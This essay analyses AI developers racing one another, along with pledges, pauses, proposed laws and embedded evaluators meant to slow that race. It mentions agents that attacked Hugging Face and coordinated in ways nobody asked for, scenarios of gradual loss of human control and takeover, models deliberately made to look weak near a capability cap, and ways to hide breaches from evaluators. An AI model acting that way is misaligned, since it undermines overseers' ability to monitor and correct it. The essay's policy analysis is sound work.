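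Another commenter asked why the automated executives, each seeing the danger, would not negotiate an agreement and bring it to their boards. The question is a good one because the machines in Critch's scenario are skilled negotiators. They might still fail for the same reasons human executives do. An agreement needs a way to check that rivals keep it, and a loyal adviser to one company cannot make promises for another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know their payoffs exactly and still race when they cannot see whether their rivals have stopped.

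How much a company loses by being cautious also depends on the market. Christiano's figures concern saving, where a small difference matters only after an enormous amount of growth. But where customers move to whichever company is slightly ahead, as in the earlier example of two developers, a company that pauses for board meetings could lose most of its customers within a year or two.

Critch also imagines two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency becomes influential so gradually that no leader sees a reason to object. Its companies do well, and the other society copies them to keep up. Christiano asked why such a group would outcompete people who care about human welfare and invest just as carefully. Critch answered that investing in the efficient group, or imitating it, is often the easiest way to gain influence. Christiano replied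 that companies that gave their methods to foreign rivals would do worse than companies that sold their methods, so he saw no reason for the production-minded parts of two societies to cooperate better than the societies themselves. They did not settle this question.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that governments could intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about a coming extinction, leaders would learn that they and their families were going to die and would have the power to stop the companies. Shulman thought it unlikely, but possible, that the United States and China would still knowingly take huge risks. He also acknowledged that his argument would weaken if AI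 let small firms or countries match the great powers.

This seems right about the last step of the story, because leaders who receive a clear warning about their own deaths have a stronger motive to act than leaders deciding how much to spend on the climate. That motive helps less with the earlier steps, where each change is small and profitable, and with Critch's war, which leaves no time to respond. Shulman replied to the war example that a system capable enough to control nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast such a failure. Another commenter answered that leaders might trust the system with weapons because it had done well at other tasks.

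In 2021, Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that societies racing one another will gradually give up control, ending in extinction this century, and about a 3% chance that a single power will take over the world. He based both figures on judgment, not a model.

### When institutions stop needing people

In the production web, companies end up with aims that their owners do not share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose influence without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people to function. If AI can replace what people contribute, these institutions may keep growing without having to treat people well.

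Workers and customers have influence over the economy because firms need their labor and money. If most income goes to the owners of machines, production will follow what those owners want. People shape culture by writing, performing and choosing what to pass on, but AI systems could come to do much of this, and to keep people company. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Taxes on work supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries. A government that could instead raise its money from automated companies and police its streets with machines would lose a strong reason to listen to its population.

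When one institution comes to depend less on people, it can weaken their influence over others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying and on media that favor further automation, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has little reason to restrain them. In an ordinary downturn, people can use one institution against another, for instance by voting for better labor laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this remedy would fail if all the institutions became less dependent on people at the same time.

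*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many actors. In its scenario, people lose their jobs as AI use becomes widespread and then cannot afford basic needs. But losing work does not necessarily lead to that, since most pensioners can afford food without working, using savings or state support. The scenario therefore also needs governments to stop paying, and it is most plausible where citizens have already lost political influence.

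Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A different pace could change the conclusion. If progress stalled for a decade, governments would have time to find new taxes and rebuild public oversight. If AI instead improved very suddenly, one system or one state might take over before the gradual process had gone far.

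Christiano's reply to Critch applies here too. Citizens with loyal AI advisers could learn that their influence was shrinking and vote to protect it while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that good advice has often failed to overcome an organized interest, and that the people who gain from the change may have the best advisers. They think the outcome is preventable, but that preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and new research. The paper describes a mechanism and gives some historical reasons to take it seriously, but it cannot show that the process has begun.

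### Signs that a process is sustaining itself

Prices and incomes would be poor warning signs, because people in Critch's story enjoy cheap goods for years before the harm starts. It would be more useful to watch what happens when a company stops selling a risky product. If rivals take over its customers within weeks, the process does not depend on that company. Meta released new models two weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but this is weak evidence of replacement because Meta had probably been preparing its models for months and might have released them anyway. Better evidence would be a rival that changed its plans because of the withdrawal.

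Researchers can also check whether removing a cause removes its effect. If employers hire juniors again when AI becomes more expensive, the earlier cuts were reversible. If they don't, because nobody remains who can train juniors, the cuts have become permanent. If Forrester's forecast that employers will reverse half of their AI layoffs proves right, that would be evidence that the process is not yet self-sustaining.

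Trade between automated companies does little on its own to prove that they can operate without people, since ordinary businesses also buy a great deal from each other. Economists would have to trace the chain of purchases to its end and ask whether the companies could continue if people stopped buying and investing, which at present they could not. Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares fell after the report about OpenAI's revenue, which shows that investors still expect the industry to depend on paying customers.

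The same question applies to control inside organizations. A company could switch off its automated managers for a week and record how much work stops and who can do it by hand. If recovery takes longer every year, the company's decision to use automated managers is becoming harder to reverse, even if the board keeps its formal right to do so. At the software company that doubled its output, people still reviewed most code changes, so the engineers could probably return to checking everything, though they would merge fewer changes.

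A country can run a similar test by tightening its rules. If companies comply, the country still controls the process within its borders. If companies leave and it then repeals the rules, that fits the third version of the production web. A single repeal could have other causes, such as a badly written law, so the pattern would have to appear across several countries and industries.

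## Attempts to make rivals slow down together

A country that tightens its rules alone may lose companies to countries that don't, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers. In 2026, AI developers, their staff and politicians tried to get everyone to slow down at once through efforts such as pledges, pauses, joint statements, a White House accord and draft laws. By early December, the leading companies had delayed some of their training, but no effort had committed all of them to a slower pace.

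### Pledges with conditions

A company can promise in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous, so that it doesn't have to make the decision in the middle of a product launch. Anthropic made such a promise and dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with that condition lapses in a close race, because neither developer has a significant lead. In Armstrong's model, having a close rival makes a strong team careless.

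OpenAI's safety policy has had a similar exit clause since April 2025, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A credible threat to respond in kind can deter a rival from being careless. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a firm that releases early gets 4 if its rival keeps waiting, but only 2 if the rival immediately releases too, so it does better if both wait and it gets 3. OpenAI's threat is weaker, because the company said only that it might respond and would judge for itself whether the other developer's safeguards were comparable. One careless developer could also give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time.

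*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, reports that Anthropic also offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same. The article calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. A company loses nothing by making such an offer if its rivals refuse, but requiring everyone to join makes success unlikely. If a company has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%. Requiring at least three raises the chance to 82%, but the company may then have to slow down while one rival doesn't.

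### What the pauses cost

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, for 11 days. The company wanted to repair its own safeguards, so it had a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said this latest delay did not follow an accident. He wants the time to protect the model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, and to improve its alignment.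 He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

| Restraint | Length | What the company says it cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September** | 11 days | It became less competitive |
| **Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February to June** | 4 months | "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" |
| **Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January** | At least 6 weeks | A "very substantial" delay |

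Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because he estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers.

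The real cost is probably smaller. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so a delay in pretraining will affect sales only later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. That is weak evidence that investors approved, because a major stock index added Anthropic at that day's close and funds that track the index had to buy shares, as Tech Trenches points out.

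Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so rivals cannot easily tell how much the company gave up by pausing pretraining. A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that if such a public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it.

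There is better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a delay without reassigning staff.

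### The staff letter and the September endorsements

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed by the end of July, addresses a different obstacle. An engineer who thinks the work is moving too fast may keep quiet because nobody else seems worried, and colleagues may be quiet for the same reason. A long list of names shows them that others share their concern. But most signers don't decide when their employers train or release a model, and the petition asked governments to act.

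The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for one of them, rapid progress towards fully automating AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026).

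Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He says he changed his mind because AI has been helping to build its own successors since roughly the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together in ways nobody had asked for. He writes that a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

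He proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed about 90 minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also pledged to let evaluators into OpenAI.

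None of this committed anyone to a particular speed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later without breaking its word, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. The endorsements gave each company some reason to think its rivals would accept common limits, which would help in an assurance game. But Zuckerberg, whose company was about to release its own frontier models, did not join in.

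David Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, wrote that night that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he would regard their appeal as a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. This would be a fair test of their sincerity if the companies were in an assurance game and trusted one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that sincerely wants a common rule refuses to go first, because it would rather race than slow down alone.

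### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a committee of the board responsibility for the subject. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

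Six companies signed the accord together, so none had to go first. The signatories included Meta, whose chief executive had argued against a joint slowdown. Amodei writes that the accord called for steps similar to those in his own proposal for evaluators.

The companies agreed to controls and audits that do not limit how fast they may develop, so a company could pass its audit while training at full speed. The accord also does not change what a company earns by releasing early, unless an auditor publishes a bad report and customers or investors react to it.

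### Whether a joint slowdown is illegal

An agreement that limits speed could break competition law. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the companies' leaders endorsed the same essay. They call the alleged slowdown an illegal agreement, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. It does not forbid companies from making similar decisions separately, even if each knows what the others are doing. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of an agreement. Public social media posts show that the executives shared an opinion, but a court would probably want more evidence.

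The companies can also argue that they never reduced anything together, since they set no common date or speed and kept releasing models. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If OpenAI acted alone, it would have no agreement to defend. American courts usually take several months to decide whether such a complaint can proceed, so the case is probably still at an early stage.

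Even if the companies agreed to slow down for good reasons, the agreement might violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and exceptions are up to Congress. In the two-firm example, an agreement that raised both firms' payoffs from 2 to 3 would face the same objection, even if it also protected bystanders.

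Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, but an exemption broad enough to cover agreements on the speed of development might also protect an ordinary cartel. A law that directly limits all developers avoids this problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

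*Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, links to a report of a lawsuit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI.

### The law Amodei proposes

Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. The last two principles would limit how far AI may improve itself and how quickly the strongest models may advance.

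Amodei considers limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but he prefers to let an agency block the training or release of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him insisting that a company should be liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it has complied with the law.

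The most specific proposal is a limit on self-improvement that would have companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more powerful model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

A fixed wait could matter more as AI improves. Suppose a model needs 64 days to build its successor, the successor needs 32 days to build the next, and the time keeps halving. Suppose too that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

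| Wait after each model | Time to build ten successors |
| --- | --- |
| **None** | 128 days |
| **14 days** | 268 days |
| **60 days** | 728 days |
| **90 days** | 1,028 days |

If each model builds the next without a wait, the last five successors arrive within four days of one another. A 90-day wait between models gives people that long to examine each one, however fast it could build the next.

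The effect would be much weaker today, because people and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait. The wait also limits how often the newest model can contribute, but not how much it contributes each time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

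Still, the proposed 90-day wait is long compared with the industry's current schedule. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1. If the law had treated both as significant advances, the wait for the first would have ended after the second went on sale.

METR has supplied the best evidence that such a limit is needed. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the earlier speed, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay did a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

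An agency would also need reliable tests to decide which models to block. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), an analysis of a proposed federal framework, warns that the necessary methods, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors do not yet exist and would take years to build. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a particular model will become, so companies might carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

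Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid such case-by-case judgments. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A ban is simpler to announce than a set of thresholds, but an agency would still have to decide when a system had surpassed human abilities. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes new restrictions more likely, although Trump could veto them.

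### OpenAI's proposed cap

In their statement of 30 November, "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could raise this limit as safety methods improve. To move to the next level, a company would have to prove that it can handle the risks, starting by showing that people can monitor and understand what the model is doing.

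A cap resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in which firms advance only as fast as safety allows. Weaker developers would probably accept a cap more readily than an immediate stop, because they could catch up until they reached it, whereas a stop would preserve the leader's advantage. The leader has the opposite interest, since a cap would mostly restrict its own development.

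OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Pachocki has admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. For example, if two laboratories' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 600 bits, the laboratory that divides the passage into 200 pieces gets 3 bits per piece and a perplexity of 8, while the one that divides it into 300 gets 2 bits per piece and a perplexity of 4.

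A common test could fix that problem, but a developer near the cap would gain by making its model look weak, whereas developers normally try to make their models look strong. Someone outside the company would therefore have to run the test and check that the company was not holding back a better version.

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and ask every leading developer to promise the same. They name no threshold, date or enforcement body. A company that wrongly believes it has control could also carry on without knowingly breaking this promise.

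### Whether the rules would favor large firms

Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening the public to win rules that suit it. Part of his argument is sound, because the cost of testing and evaluators does not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in November, but 10% of the funds of a rival with $500 million.

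How much a law harms start-ups depends on whom it covers. Amodei's proposal would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a small company that builds products on existing models would be exempt. It would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, who might have forced prices down. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies put less of their resources into speed when they have fewer competitors, so a rule that protects large companies may also reduce the danger from racing.

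The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics' case than Amodei's essays are. In October a draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress became public. Under the draft, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks, evaluating models and reporting incidents. Anthropic then promised to revise the part about state laws.

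Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, points out that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He proposes testing the company by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his priorities, but his speed limit, at least, had no bill text or sponsor yet.

Another criticism applies whatever anyone's motives are. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as "a complete solution".

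### How much time the lead over China allows

A law that binds only American developers would give them limited extra time. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so it would seldom allow even one extra year.

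American developers can use up their lead gradually. A nine-month lead would last 18 months if they advanced at half the speed of Chinese developers, and three years if they advanced at three-quarters of the speed. Either way, they would gain nine months compared with developing at full speed. Any additional time would have to come from slower development in China or from stronger export controls, which Amodei also supports.

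He therefore ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. According to ABC News, he thinks the easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still, though he argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each country with enough to deter an attack.

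OpenAI made a similar appeal in 2026, when Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body would need the consent of both the US and China, and Trump opposes global AI regulation.

### What an evaluator would have to detect

Someone must check that companies keep to any limit on speed. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to this and compares them to the supervisors some bank regulators place inside banks. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, check whether the company follows its safety commitments, and report incidents. He concedes that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years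 to Understand His Models*, treats this as the most important admission in Amodei's essay.

What the evaluators would look for depends on the limit.

| Limit | Breach to detect | Useful evidence | How a company might hide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Delay before pretraining** | A large run starts early | Computer use and electricity records | Splitting it into smaller experiments |
| **Wait before using a new model for research** | Staff use it to improve the next model | Logs of who used which model, and for what | Calling the work safety research |
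| **Cap on capability** | A model exceeds the cap | Tests run by outsiders | Keeping a stronger version out of the tests |
| **Safeguards before training** | The safeguards don't work | Attempted break-ins and staff interviews | Choosing which systems the evaluators see |

The second limit is the hardest to check, because safety work and capability work can overlap. A researcher who asks a new model to find out why an older one gives wrong answers may be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say anyone will check Anthropic's 14 days or publish a record of them. The easiest improvement would be for Anthropic to automatically limit the new model to a short list of approved projects and let evaluators read the log.

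Evaluators also need access that companies are reluctant to give. According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, help lead a consortium to develop verification technology. This technology should be able to confirm facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, without revealing the company's methods.

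Rivals also have to learn the result of an evaluation. If an evaluator confirms that Anthropic has waited but the report stays inside Anthropic, OpenAI gets no reassurance. But an organization that worked at several developers and passed details of their schedules between them could create the evidence of coordination that a competition lawsuit needs. Publishing only whether each company has kept to its limit would avoid most of that risk.

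The speed of evaluation also matters. If evaluators need a month to analyze the logs, they will discover a breach of the 14-day rule after the wait is over and the company has gained from it. Late discovery could still deter breaches if the company must keep its records and a regulator can impose a penalty afterwards. Anthropic's rule is voluntary, and the only penalty at present for breaking it is embarrassment.
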